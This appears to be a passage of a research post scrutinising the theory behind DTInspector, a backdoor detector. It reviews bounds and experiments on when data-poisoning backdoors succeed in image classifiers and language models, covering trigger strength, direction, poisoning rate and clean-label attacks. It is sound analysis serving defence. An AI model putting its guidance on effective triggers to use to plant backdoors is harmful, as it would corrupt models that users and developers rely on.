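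Now suppose the model fails to learn the trigger and gives the patched frog a probability of only 0.02 of being an airplane. The loss on the target label is 3.91, and the difference is 3.89. The last term is now hundreds of times larger, which on the paper's interpretation allows a high ASR, even though the model has not learned from the poisoned sample.

This happens because the last term compares the probability of "frog" before poisoning with the probability of "airplane" afterwards. A successful attack replaces one confident prediction with another, so both losses are low.

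The AAAI abstract also compares patched frogs with real airplanes in a single model, whereas the theorem compares one image under two models and two labels. In an attack that changes labels, the theorem's last term includes no real airplanes. Even a sound version of the theorem would not show that a backdoored model is more confident on poisoned samples than on clean ones.

### What follows from leaving out the trigger

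If the trigger really is absent from the formula, identical frogs carry two different labels. In the running example, 0.56% of them say "airplane" and the rest say "frog". A model that sees no patch can't tell the two groups apart, so it must give them the same probabilities. For a frog, the average loss is

$$-a_z \ln p_t - (1-a_z)\ln p_z$$

which is lowest at $p_t = a_z$ and $p_z = 1 - a_z$. The best model therefore gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0056 on every frog, including the poisoned ones, and the attack fails completely.

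This is a known result about wrong labels in general. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) shows that the network with the lowest cross-entropy outputs the rate at which each label occurs. *Label Noise* (2023) shows that no other output reaches that minimum.

The prediction would flip only if the attacker relabeled more than half of the frogs. The model would then also call unpatched frogs airplanes, because a patched frog without its trigger is the same as an ordinary one. The theorem assumes that the attack is effective and leaves predictions on clean data unchanged, and no attack could do both in this case.

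The same assumption also reverses the claim about confidence. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* proves that, as long as wrong labels are rare enough, correctly labeled samples have a lower loss than mislabeled samples with the same label. Real airplanes would have a loss of almost zero and the poisoned frogs a loss of 5.2, so the model would be much less confident on the poisoned samples. (These are properties of an ideal model. A real network could still memorise some of the mislabeled frogs.)

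Three of the six attacks tested are clean-label attacks. For these, the assumption leaves no difference to analyze, because ignoring the change to the images makes the poisoned data the same as the clean data. The two risks are then the same, and so are the models that minimise them.

Wang and colleagues may have meant the assumption only as a convenient approximation, but a change that looks small to a person can determine a model's prediction, and their detector relies on this. Their triggers also aren't all small, as one test uses a 12-by-12 red square that covers 14% of a CIFAR-10 image.

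### Two errors in the appendix, and a repair

The second step of the proof compares the backdoored model's loss for the true label with its loss for the target label on the same poisoned sample. When the proof combines its results, it replaces the backdoored model's loss for the true label with the clean model's. The appendix gives no reason for this substitution. Its assumption that the two models agree applies only to samples whose labels the attacker didn't change, and $D_z$ contains only samples whose labels the attacker changed.

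If the samples carry the trigger, this replacement makes a large difference. Say the backdoored model gives a patched frog 0.97 for "airplane" and 0.01 for "frog". Its losses on the two labels are 0.03 and 4.61, so they differ by about 4.57. With the clean model's loss in place of the second figure, the difference shrinks to 0.01. Under cross-entropy, the original difference is

$$\ell(g_a^*(x_i), z) - \ell(g_a^*(x_i), t) = \ln\frac{p_t}{p_z}$$

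which is how far the target label's score is ahead of the true label's. The target label has to be ahead of the true label for the attack to succeed, so the proof replaces an informative quantity with one that can be tiny for a working backdoor. (The proof takes absolute values, which would have hidden which label was ahead in any case.)

The other error is that the appendix defines $\hat R$ as a sum over the training samples, when it has to be an average to be comparable with the risk. For 50,000 images with a mean loss of 0.1, the sum is 5,000. A related problem is that the theorem's last term gives each poisoned sample a weight of $a_z$ instead of $1/n$. In the running example, $a_z$ is 278 times as large as $1/n$. This makes the bound looser but not false. Wang and colleagues also describe $\sum_z a_z |D_z|$ as the number of poisoned samples, but it equals about 1.4 for the 250 poisoned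 images in the example.

Both errors are repairable if one keeps the trigger in the notation. Let $x_i$ be the original photograph and $x_i'$ the same photograph with the patch. The second step then compares the backdoored model's loss on "frog" for the unpatched image with its loss on "airplane" for the patched one. A stealthy backdoored model should treat an unpatched frog as the clean model does, so the replacement becomes reasonable. With the correct weights, the last term is

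$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_z \sum_{x_i \in D_z} \left|\ell(g^*(x_i), z) - \ell(g_a^*(x_i'), t)\right|$$

The repair also removes the problem of identical images with two labels. But the left-hand side is still extra loss on clean data, and the successful attack with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97 still adds almost nothing to the last term. With $M = 13.8$ and 250 poisoned samples out of 50,000, this term can't exceed 0.14. The Rademacher term for a network that can fit any labels is about 28, so confidence on the poisoned samples would affect less than 1% of the bound.

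The AAAI version has the same inequality, including the weights $a_z$, and makes the same assumption about the trigger. It refers to supplementary material for the proof. A different proof could justify the replaced loss, but the theorem would still be about clean data rather than ASR.

Later theory starts from a different quantity. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves one bound for errors on clean inputs and another for failures of the trigger on new inputs. The second bound holds only for triggers that meet certain conditions, because a good fit to the poisoned training set doesn't guarantee attack success in general. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reviews earlier results, two of which also bound the risk on inputs that carry the trigger. These separate theorems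 don't repair Theorem 1 or support its interpretation.

### The intuition that survives

A small patch on an image of a frog barely affects a clean model's prediction, so the model might assign "airplane" a probability of 0.001. A backdoored model has to rank "airplane" above "frog" on such images. If a model trained on the poisoned samples still gives them probabilities close to a clean model's, it has probably not learned the trigger. The informative comparison is therefore between the two models' probabilities for the same label on the same patched image.

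A rise from 0.001 to 0.97 clearly shows that the poisoned samples changed the model, but a rise to 0.55 would also flip the prediction. Since the model's output on the poisoned samples must change, there is good reason to look at how the model fits them, but that doesn't imply that its final confidence must be close to 1, or higher than its confidence on real airplanes.

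## Which theorems do link the fit to poisoned data with attack success?

The simplest sound link between fit and success is arithmetic about averages. Take a population of images in which a share $\rho$ carry the trigger and the target label, and a model that gets a share $r$ of the whole population wrong. Its errors on triggered inputs are part of that total, so its error rate on triggered inputs satisfies

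$$r_{\text{trig}} \leq \frac{r}{\rho}$$

If the model is wrong on 0.2% of all images and 1% of the images carry the trigger, it fails on at most 20% of the triggered images, so ASR is at least 80%. If only 0.1% carry the trigger, the upper limit on the failure rate is 200%, so the calculation doesn't guarantee any minimum ASR.

This mixture bound allows for the worst case, in which every error falls on a triggered input. A CIFAR-10 classifier with a benign accuracy of 93% has a total error near 7%, so the bound gives no information until the poisoning rate passes about 7%, or 3,500 images. Turner and colleagues got high success rates with about 75 poisoned images, so a bound that gives no information is not evidence that an attack will fail.

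Dividing by $\rho$ is necessary when only the total is known. The Markov bounds avoid this by using loss or confidence on the poisoned samples alone, but unlike $r$, they don't extend to new images. Extending a result from training images to new ones requires further assumptions, which differ considerably between the published theorems.

### When triggered inputs look like clean ones

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, a different group from the one behind DTInspector, extend the mixture bound to models that output probabilities. They consider two classes. Each training sample has a probability $\rho$ of becoming a poisoned sample, in which case the attacker adds a fixed vector (the trigger) to it and gives it the target label. Their results cover many loss functions. If the loss is simply the absolute difference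 between two probabilities, the upper bound for triggered inputs becomes

$$r_{\text{bd}} \leq \frac{r_{\text{poi}} + h}{\rho}$$

Here $r_{\text{bd}}$ is one minus the model's mean confidence in the target label on triggered inputs. The model therefore classifies at least a fraction $1 - 2r_{\text{bd}}$ of these inputs as the target label. The quantity $r_{\text{poi}}$ is the average distance between the model's probabilities and the best possible ones on new data from the same poisoned mixture.

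The extra term $h$ accounts for overlap between patched and clean images. Where the two look alike, the best possible predictor has to split its confidence between the two labels, so even a perfect learner would fail on some triggered inputs. The term is the probability that a clean sample lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction, using the class for which this probability is higher. Suppose clean images follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ in that direction and the poisoning rate is 0.5%. A trigger of length $12s$ then gives $h = 0.0027$, which adds 0.54 to the bound and makes it nearly useless. A trigger of length $16s$ adds only 0.013.

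A companion theorem gives a lower bound on $r_{\text{bd}}$. If the trigger is too short to move images out of regions where clean data are common, the model must often fail on the triggered images, however well it has learned the mixture.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the two bounds that an attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, the trigger's magnitude and the trigger's direction relative to the clean data. The poisoning rate must be high enough to control the model's output on triggered inputs but low enough to preserve its performance on clean data. A trigger of greater magnitude helps with both. The best direction is the one in which clean data thin out fastest, because a trigger of a given magnitude then moves images furthest from any that the model has learned to classify differently.

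An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested the effect of trigger magnitude, using a 3-by-3-pixel corner patch and a poisoning rate of 5%. With a pixel value of 1 (out of 255), the backdoored model assigned 51% of triggered inputs to the target label. That rose to 80% at a value of 10 and 99% at 30, and benign accuracy rose too, from 82% to 93%. A simulation with two-dimensional data varied both the trigger's angle and its length. The attack failed least often when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the two class means, which was also the direction in which the data varied least.

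For a fixed poisoning rate and normally distributed data, they show that the trigger's squared length has to grow in proportion to $\ln n$ for the attack to succeed as the number of training samples $n$ grows. If the clean data don't vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds, which may explain why attacks with invisible triggers work. Success here means that the backdoored model's risk on clean and triggered data stays within some constant multiple of a clean model's risk as $n$ grows. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* points out that this constant could be very large, in which case the definition guarantees little.

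The theorem is about fit to new data from the poisoned mixture, so a network that has memorised its training set can be almost certain about every poisoned sample and still have a large $r_{\text{poi}}$. The bound supports the idea that learning the poisoned task well leads to attack success, but we can't use it to infer success from training confidence alone.

### From patched airplanes to patched frogs

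Yu and colleagues do start from the training loss. Their theorem covers clean-label attacks on neural networks, where the difficulty is that the model never sees a patched frog labeled "airplane" during training. Leaving out terms that shrink as the training set grows or as certain conditions hold more exactly, the bound has the form

$$\text{share of trigger failures} \;\lesssim\; \lambda\,\frac{L + \mathfrak{R}}{q}$$

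$L$ is the mean cross-entropy loss over the whole poisoned training set, including the clean samples, and $\mathfrak{R}$ is again a Rademacher complexity. The denominator $q$ is the share of the target class that carries the trigger. The one-poison paper summarises this bound as roughly $L/\rho$, with the poisoning rate $\rho$ in place of $q$. With ten equal classes, $q$ is ten times $\rho$, but the theorem's constant can absorb that factor. The theorem doesn't specify this constant, so the bound shows how failures depend on the loss but can't produce a number for a particular model.

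The theorem has three conditions, which refer to a second network trained on clean data:

- On average, the clean network gives patched airplanes a low probability of being airplanes.
- The trigger looks much the same on images of every class. The factor $\lambda$ measures how far this fails, and it equals 1 for a fixed patch.
- The difference between the backdoored and the clean network's probabilities for "airplane" is about the same on the trigger alone as on an image with the trigger added.

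Some invented numbers show how the proof uses the conditions. Suppose the backdoored network gives a patched airplane a probability of 0.97 of being an airplane, and the clean network gives it 0.05. The difference of 0.92 must come from the poisoning. If the third condition holds to within 0.02 for every image, the difference on the trigger alone is at least 0.90. Applying the condition again to a frog with the same trigger gives a difference of at least 0.88. The clean network's probability can't be negative, so the backdoored network gives the patched frog a probability of at least 0.88 of being an airplane, and the attack succeeds.

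The first condition addresses the problem that makes confidence hard to interpret in clean-label attacks. If the clean network gives the patched airplane 0.95 because it still looks like an airplane, the difference is only 0.02, and we can't conclude anything about whether patched frogs will be classified as airplanes. Turner and colleagues were in this situation when they patched undistorted airplanes and the attack failed.

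Yu and colleagues also explain why the bound contains the loss and not just the share of training samples that the model gets wrong. They write that the model has to learn the poisoned data very well, and that "just classifying the poison data correct is not enough." In the example, if the model gives the patched airplane a probability of 0.51 for "airplane," the same steps guarantee only 0.42 for the patched frog, and "frog" might get more. This is probably the closest that published theory comes to the claim in the DTInspector papers, but it concerns the conditions under which the proof guarantees success. Yu and colleagues attribute the use of the loss to a scaling step in the proof, and a patched frog with a probability of 0.42 for "airplane" may still be classified as one.

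The third condition is the hardest to check because it concerns the trained backdoored network itself. Yu and colleagues argue that it can hold when the trigger is a shortcut, meaning that adding it lets a linear rule separate the poisoned images from the rest. Their result applies to some networks that are very confident on every training sample, but training might produce a network that it doesn't cover.

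They tested the conditions on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 1% of the training images, changing each pixel by at most 16/255. For the first condition, they measured a clean model's loss on triggered images, which should be high. To check whether the trigger is a shortcut, they measured the loss of a two-layer network used to distinguish triggered images from untriggered ones, which should be low if it is.

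| Trigger | Clean model's loss on triggered images | Two-layer network's loss | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same random noise on every image | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Noise computed to mislead a clean model | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% |
| Noise computed to be a shortcut | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% |
| Their combination of the last two | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% |

Their ASR includes real target-class images, so its minimum is about 10%. Noise that met only one condition scored little more than that, while noise that combined the conditions worked well. When they doubled the limit to 32/255, plain random noise reached 99% ASR, and at that limit it also misled the clean model (a loss of 6.28) and was easy to separate. These results support the conditions but don't test the role of $L$, because the comparison varies the trigger and not how well the model fits it.

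### One poisoned sample

With a single poisoned sample among 50,000, $1/\rho$ is 50,000. The mixture bound then guarantees something only if the model's total error is below 0.002%. The theory in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* avoids the division by $\rho$ but asks for a number of poisoned samples in proportion to the input dimension. Ignoring constants, that comes to about 61,500 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values and a failure rate of 5%. Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack can succeed when the poisoning rate tends to zero, and conjectured that the answer depends on the data and on the learning algorithm. (If a classifier copies the label of the single nearest training sample, one poisoned sample controls its neighbourhood. If it takes a vote among the nearest eleven, one sample is outnumbered.)

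*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* gives conditions under which one poisoned sample is enough for a backdoor attack to succeed. The linear model computes a score $f^\top x$ and predicts the attacker's label if the score is zero or more. The attacker knows the number of training samples $n$, a bound $R$ on their length, the training method and its regularisation constant $C$, and a bound $B$ on the size of the scores, but doesn't know any individual training sample. The attacker draws a random direction and places one sample $x_p$ with label $+1$ at distance $r$ in that direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to every training sample, so with high probability the cosine of the angle between the direction and each sample is below some small $\tau$.

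The learner minimises the hinge loss, which penalises a sample whenever its score on the correct side is below 1, plus a penalty on large weights. Suppose the poisoned sample's score were still below 1 at the end of training. At the minimum, the weights $f$ equal $C$ times the sum of all the samples that still incur a penalty, each with the sign of its label. The poisoned sample contributes $r^2$ to its own score, and all the others together can take away at most $n\tau R r$, so

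$$f^\top x_p \;\geq\; C\,(r^2 - n\tau R r)$$

If $r$ is large enough, the right-hand side exceeds 1, which contradicts the assumption, so the model must fit the poisoned sample. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds $B x_p$ to an input $x$. The score is then at least $-B + B \cdot 1 = 0$, and every triggered input gets the attacker's label.

The proof does use the fit to the poisoned sample, but it needs only modest confidence. A logistic function would map a score of 1 to a probability of 0.73, and even a smaller positive score $s$ is enough if the patch is $B/s$ times $x_p$. An attacker who can choose the trigger's strength after training can therefore make up for low confidence with a stronger trigger.

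The theorem for neural networks follows the same two steps. It covers very wide ReLU networks without bias terms (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero), trained with squared error and with weights that stay near their random starting values. First, a large enough poisoned sample eventually gets a score above $1 - \varphi$, where $\varphi$ is a chosen tolerance. The second step requires the score to still be above that level when training ends. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so adding a large multiple of $x_p$ to a clean input yields a large positive score, provided that the output doesn't change too sharply around $x_p$. Networks with bias terms generally don't scale this way.

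For 50,000 images of length at most 1 with 3,072 pixel values each, $\tau = 0.1$ holds for all of them with probability above 99%. With $C = 1$, the poisoned sample then has to be about 5,000 times as long as the longest clean image. No valid image could be that long, and a simple check on the range of pixel values would catch it. The paper leaves detectability out of scope, so the theorem isn't a counterexample to DTInspector. It also reports that attacks on real datasets reached an ASR of 100% with much shorter samples than the worst-case bound requires. If the attacker knows a direction that is unused in the clean data, such as a pixel that is always black, the required length drops to $1/\sqrt{C}$.

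### A good fit with little effect

In the results so far, a better fit to the poisoned data never hurts the attacker. But a better fit can coincide with a weaker attack. Flynn and colleagues find that ASR peaks and then falls as the training trigger's strength $\alpha$ rises, if the trigger used at test time keeps a fixed strength. That strength can be limited in practice, since a sticker on a stop sign, for instance, can't be arbitrarily large.

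This happens because a strong trigger needs little weight. The model is a regularised linear classifier, so the trigger adds its strength $\alpha$ times the learned weight to the score. When $\alpha$ is very large, even a tiny weight puts the poisoned samples far on the target side. Their loss is then close to zero, so they no longer increase the weight, and the penalty on large weights keeps it small. For logistic loss, the weight on the trigger shrinks at least as fast as $\ln\alpha/\alpha$. In the limit of unlimited data, the loss on the poisoned samples goes to zero and the classifier converges to one trained only on the clean samples. It fits the poisoned samples perfectly but has no working backdoor at the fixed strength.

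These invented numbers follow the paper's formulas for a case with far more samples than dimensions, where training and new samples behave alike. Clean samples score an average of 2 on the correct side, scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger has strength 5 when the attacker uses it.

| Trigger strength in training | Average margin on poisoned samples | Confidence at that margin | Learned weight on the trigger | ASR |
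|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.16 | 12% |

The weight is the sum of the clean score and the poisoned margin, divided by the training strength. In the second row, it is $(2+6)/50 = 0.16$. A trigger of strength 5 adds only 0.8 to the score, which is too little to overcome contrary evidence of 2. The attack therefore fails, even though confidence on the poisoned samples has risen.

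This is a counterexample to the claim that high confidence on the poisoned samples is enough for the attack to succeed. It depends on the trigger's strength differing before and after training, since an attacker who could also use strength 50 after training would succeed almost every time. It therefore doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who find that longer triggers are always better but assume the same trigger before and after training.

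In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Flynn and colleagues used about 9,600 training images of airplanes and automobiles and a 2-by-2-pixel corner patch. The fixed trigger brightened each of the four pixels by about 14% of the full range, while the training trigger ranged from 0 to about 43%. Over 25 runs, the peak in ASR appeared for both logistic regression and ResNet-18, which they trained for 50 epochs. For logistic regression, they also measured the weight on the trigger, which peaked as the theory predicts. For ResNet-18, they measured only benign accuracy and ASR, so its high confidence on the strongly marked samples is only an inference.

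In the squared-loss version of the theory, a low poisoning rate also limits the alignment with the trigger. This alignment is $A\alpha/(B + C\alpha^2)$, where $A$ and $C$ are roughly proportional to the poisoning rate when that rate is small, and $B$ doesn't depend on it. The highest alignment the attacker can achieve is $A/(2\sqrt{BC})$, which is then roughly proportional to the square root of the poisoning rate. With a hundredth of the poison, the best attack has about a tenth of the alignment and needs a training trigger about ten times as strong. If the training trigger is already strong, however, raising the poisoning rate can lower the alignment.

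### Does any theorem show that high confidence is necessary?

None of these theorems sets a minimum confidence that a successful attack must reach. They show that, under certain conditions, fitting the poisoned data implies attack success. The DTInspector papers' claim that a successful attack "requires" high confidence needs an argument in the opposite direction, from success to confidence.

Flynn and colleagues' formula for the attack success rate (ASR) suggests that no theorem can show, for linear classifiers in general, that a high ASR requires confident predictions on the poisoned training samples. When the trigger has the same strength in training and in use, ASR is $\Phi(M/\sigma)$, where $M$ is the average margin on triggered inputs, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An ASR of 95% needs $M/\sigma$ to be about 1.65. If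 $\sigma = 0.2$, a margin of 0.33 is enough, and the confidence at that margin is only 0.58. A heavy penalty on large weights can keep both $M$ and $\sigma$ that small. A theorem that high ASR requires confidence would therefore need assumptions about how strongly the victim regularises the model and how long training lasts.

| Result | Model and attack | What it bounds | Role of fit or confidence | At small poisoning rates |
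|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture bound | Any classifier | Failures on triggered inputs | Uses total error on new data from the mixture | Empty once the rate falls below the total error |
| Statistical bounds of Wang and colleagues | Two classes, fixed trigger, changed labels | Risk on clean and triggered inputs, from above and below | Uses fit to new data from the mixture, not training confidence | Upper bound grows as the rate falls; vanishing rates left open |
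| Yu and colleagues | Neural networks, clean-label attacks | Failures on triggered inputs | Low training loss suffices if three conditions on the trigger hold | Grows in inverse proportion to the poisoned share of the target class |
| *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* | Linear models and wide ReLU networks without bias terms | Guarantees the attacker's output on triggered inputs | The model must fit the poisoned sample, but a modest score is enough | One sample suffices if it is large enough |
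| Flynn and colleagues | Regularised linear classifiers, two classes | ASR in the high-dimensional limit | Loss on poisoned samples can vanish while ASR falls | For squared loss, the best alignment falls with the square root of the rate |

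## What have experiments measured?

Since none of these theorems makes high confidence necessary, the claim depends on measurements. Wang and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, which reached an accuracy of 85.85% without poison. They then trained it with BadNets poison at increasing rates, recording ASR and the average confidence on poisoned samples and on clean training images with the same label. The clean average stayed roughly level while the other two rose. When ASR reached 85%, mean confidence was 0.95 on the poisoned samples and 0.92 on the clean images. (They call this 3.3% higher, which is the ratio of the two figures. The difference is three percentage points.)

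In their preprint, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with TrojanNN, SIG, Refool and the label-consistent attack, and again found higher average confidence on the poisoned samples. They also plotted the distribution of confidence across individual images. The AAAI version has nine such plots, for the six attacks and the three BadNets variants. They report that in all nine, most poisoned samples had significantly higher confidence than the clean samples.

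### What is 0.95 an average of?

Neither version gives a formula for confidence. Both refer to the confidences of poisoned and clean training data "in the target label", which most naturally means the probability of "airplane", averaged over all the poisoned samples. With that reading, the Markov bound gives the 90% minimum worked out earlier for the poisoned samples, while the ASR on new images is 85%.

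The bound fails if the figure is the probability of the top class. It also fails if the average covers only the poisoned samples that the model classifies as airplanes, because a model that classified only half of the poisoned samples that way could still average 0.95 on that half. The average may be limited to those samples, since the DTInspector preprint sorts training data by confidence within each predicted label.

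If 0.95 is the mean probability of the target label over all the poisoned samples, the two numbers also limit confidence on triggered inputs, which Wang and colleagues don't report. The attack failed on 15% of them, and a failed image gives the target label at most 1/2. Even if the model were certain about every success, mean confidence on triggered inputs could be no higher than

$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.925$$

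Mean confidence on triggered inputs was at least 0.025 lower than the 0.95 measured on the poisoned samples, and possibly much lower. In the toy model with normally distributed contrary evidence, an attack success rate of 84% corresponded to a mean confidence of only 0.70. The measured 0.95 could be higher because the network partly memorised the poisoned samples. Alternatively, real images may vary more than the toy ones, so that the patch easily changes the prediction for most frogs but fails to change it for a few. Measuring confidence on triggered inputs would help to distinguish these explanations, since it should be close to 0.925 under the second.

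The size of the gap is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues report the two means without a standard deviation or the number of runs, and they call differences significant without naming a test. In their other results, ASR was 78% with 50 poisoned images and above 90% with 250, so the 85% point probably used a number in between. A quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.95 can have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05}$, or 0.22. The standard error of the mean is then at most 0.031 for 50 images and 0.014 for 250. In the worst case, a gap of 0.03 is only one or two standard errors, before counting variation between training runs. The real spread is probably smaller, and the gap has the same direction across several attacks, so I wouldn't dismiss it as noise.

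### Plots that contain only successes

For the distribution plots, Wang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate in steps of 0.1 percentage points until ASR passed 95%. (The variant with one source class may be an exception, since they list it elsewhere with an ASR of 90.80%.) The plots therefore show poisoned samples only from successful attacks. If failed attacks produced the same distributions, high confidence would not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. This could plausibly happen with Turner and colleagues' patched but undistorted airplanes, because the model can recognise them without the patch.

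The curves for increasing poisoning rates are better evidence because they include weaker attacks. But raising the poisoning rate changes both confidence and attack success, so the curves support a correlation and can't show whether an attack would still succeed if confidence fell for some other reason.

The comparison with clean images also has to be interpreted differently for different attacks. In the toy model, a clean frog favours "frog" by 4 on average. Suppose clean airplanes favour "airplane" by the same amount, which gives them a mean confidence of 0.97. A trigger worth 6 has an ASR of 98%, but the patched frogs have a mean confidence of only 0.84 because their content still counts against the label. Their mean confidence would be higher than that of the clean airplanes only if the trigger were worth more than 8. A BadNets attack can therefore be highly successful even when the model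 is less confident on poisoned samples than on clean ones.

In a clean-label attack that leaves the content intact, the trigger adds to evidence that already favours the label. A trigger worth only 1 raises the mean confidence of airplanes from 0.97 to 0.99, although its ASR on frogs is about 0.1%. Higher confidence on poisoned samples is therefore weak evidence of success for SIG and Refool. (The label-consistent attack is harder to place, because it distorts the images first.)

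*BackdoorBench* includes BadNets runs in which real networks had no lower loss on poisoned training samples than on clean ones. Loss alone doesn't establish that an attack can succeed under those conditions.

### Would the gap survive in a more certain network?

The network that produced the 0.95 and 0.92 was not very confident on its clean training images. If another network had a mean confidence of 0.999 on clean images, its mean on poisoned images could be at most 0.001 higher. The logits might still differ noticeably. With two classes, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to logit margins of 6.9 and 9.2. A very small gap in probability therefore wouldn't mean that the network responds to clean and poisoned images in the same way.

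Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data with BadNets, trained normally for 20 epochs, and picked out the 1% of training images with the lowest loss. Only 26% of those images were poisoned. That is more than the 10% expected from a random pick, but most of the images the model fitted best were clean. The attack success rate in this setting is 100%. Li and colleagues attribute the low share of poisoned images to clean losses falling until they overlap with the poisoned ones.

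The share was 21% on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 89% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean data was higher on GTSRB (97%) than on CIFAR-10 (85%), so high clean accuracy doesn't necessarily erase the difference. These figures come from ranking images from all classes together, and ranking only images with the target label could give different results.

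### Fast fitting and final success

Li and colleagues also recorded training loss on poisoned samples and concluded that the stronger the attack, the faster its loss falls. The nine attacks they tested fit this pattern. Three attacks had a loss that was not close to zero after two epochs: SIG, and two designed around a network's internal features, Latent Backdoor and Feature Collision. These had the lowest ASRs, at 99.46%, 99.13% and 88.52% respectively. But the other six had ASRs from 99.76% to 100%, so eight of the nine attacks were within one percentage point of each other.

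Attack success rates varied more widely when Li and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 1%. BadNets still reached 99.52%, but SIG fell to 62.13% and the label-consistent attack to 54.39%. Li and colleagues present loss curves at that poisoning rate only for BadNets. Curves for the other two attacks would show whether a model can fit poisoned samples well even when the trigger fails on more than a third of new images.

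### Margins measured without any poisoned samples

A different line of work looks at scores before the softmax, where there is no ceiling at 1. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, who are not the group behind DTInspector, search for the input that gives each class its largest possible margin:

$$r_c = \max_{x} \left[ z_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} z_k(x) \right]$$

They start from 30 images of random noise, repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase the margin, and keep the best result. The search uses neither poisoned samples nor triggered inputs, and the input it finds need not resemble either. They expect $r_c$ to be abnormally large for the target label, because repeatedly training on the same pattern raises that label's score and suppresses the others.

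Their argument for a linear model explains how this relates to confidence. Suppose the model fits every training sample with a margin of at least $\tau$. A clean frog then favours "frog" over "airplane" by at least $\tau$, and the same frog with the trigger $v$ added favours "airplane" by at least $\tau$. The trigger has to account for the whole change, so

$$w_t^\top v - w_s^\top v \geq 2\tau$$

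where $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the weights for "airplane" and "frog". If $\tau$ is 3, the trigger contributes at least 6.

Half of this comes from assuming that the model is as confident on poisoned samples as on clean ones. For the attack to succeed on that frog, the trigger only needs to contribute more than $\tau$, enough to cancel the contrary evidence. A working trigger must therefore strongly affect the scores, but the patched frog's margin can be barely above zero. This supports a version of the necessity claim about the trigger's contribution, not the final confidence.

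In most of their experiments, Wang, Xiang and colleagues also chose the number of poisoned samples to ensure a high attack success rate (ASR). Among these attacks, abnormal margins weren't closely related to ASR. With a one-pixel trigger, the average ASR was 91% and the target label stood out in all 30 CIFAR-10 models. With a single-colour patch applied to one source class, the average ASR was 98%, but the target label stood out in only 77% of models.

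Their test of the label-consistent attack covers a much wider range, with ten models at each level of poisoning:

| Share poisoned | ASR | Models in which the target label's margin stood out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

They call these shares poisoning rates, but a clean-label attack can't poison 25% of the CIFAR-10 data, because each class makes up only 10% of it. The shares are presumably of the target class, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments, and would then equal 20, 75, 300 and 1,250 images. The single model flagged in the first row may well be a false alarm, since the method also flagged about 13% of clean CIFAR-10 models.

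This is better evidence for a correlation than a set of successful attacks would be, because it includes one attack that failed and one that partly worked. But both columns again depend on the amount of poison. At an ASR of 65%, four of the ten models had no abnormal margin, but without each model's ASR, we cannot tell whether the attack worked least well in those four.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained five models on BadNets-poisoned data with differential privacy, which limits how much each training sample can affect the model and adds noise to the updates. For all classes, the maximum margin over all possible inputs shrank considerably, though the target label's margin still stood out in all five models. Benign accuracy fell to 58%, from about 92% with normal training, but the attack success rate fell only from nearly 100% to 88%. A backdoor can thus remain fairly reliable when margins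 are much smaller in absolute terms, as long as the trigger still outweighs the rest of the image. Because the margins were maximums over all possible inputs, the experiment doesn't establish how confident the models were on their poisoned samples.

### How much does one more poisoned sample change?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data and builds a defence on that assumption. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's expected output on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training examples contain it. The feature is strong if adding one more such training example changes this output substantially, so strength differs from confidence.

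Suppose the average probability of "airplane" on patched images rises from 0.10 to 0.70 as the number of patched training images goes from 10 to 30. Each additional image adds 0.03 on average. Images with wings might get a probability of 0.99, but the training set already has thousands of winged airplanes, so one more adds almost nothing. By this definition the patch is the stronger feature, although the model is less confident on patched images. Estimating $g_\phi$ for a trigger requires training models with many different poison counts, so the results would include failed attacks as well as successful ones.

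### Averages over tokens

Wang and colleagues leave language models to future work, and their measurements don't transfer directly to such models. The sampling results for code-summary models described earlier cover only triggered inputs, not the models' confidence on their poisoned training samples.

Averaging confidence over the tokens of a text output can also be misleading. Suppose the attacker's target is a fixed sentence of 20 tokens. After the trigger, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and each later token 0.99, given the tokens before it. Mean confidence per token is 0.94, close to the figure for poisoned images on CIFAR-10. But the model produces the full sentence only about 4% of the time when sampling, and never under greedy decoding if another first token is more probable. Whether the backdoor activates depends on the first token, while the probabilities of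 the other 19 mostly reflect how well the model has learned the sentence. It would be useful to report the first token's probability separately, on both the poisoned training samples and new triggered inputs.

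## Can a defender find a backdoor by looking at confidence?

A detector based on the claim is a practical but imperfect test of it, because the detector could work for other reasons.

### How DTInspector works

DTInspector, from Wang and colleagues, takes a trained model and its training data and examines one label at a time. For the label "airplane", it does the following:

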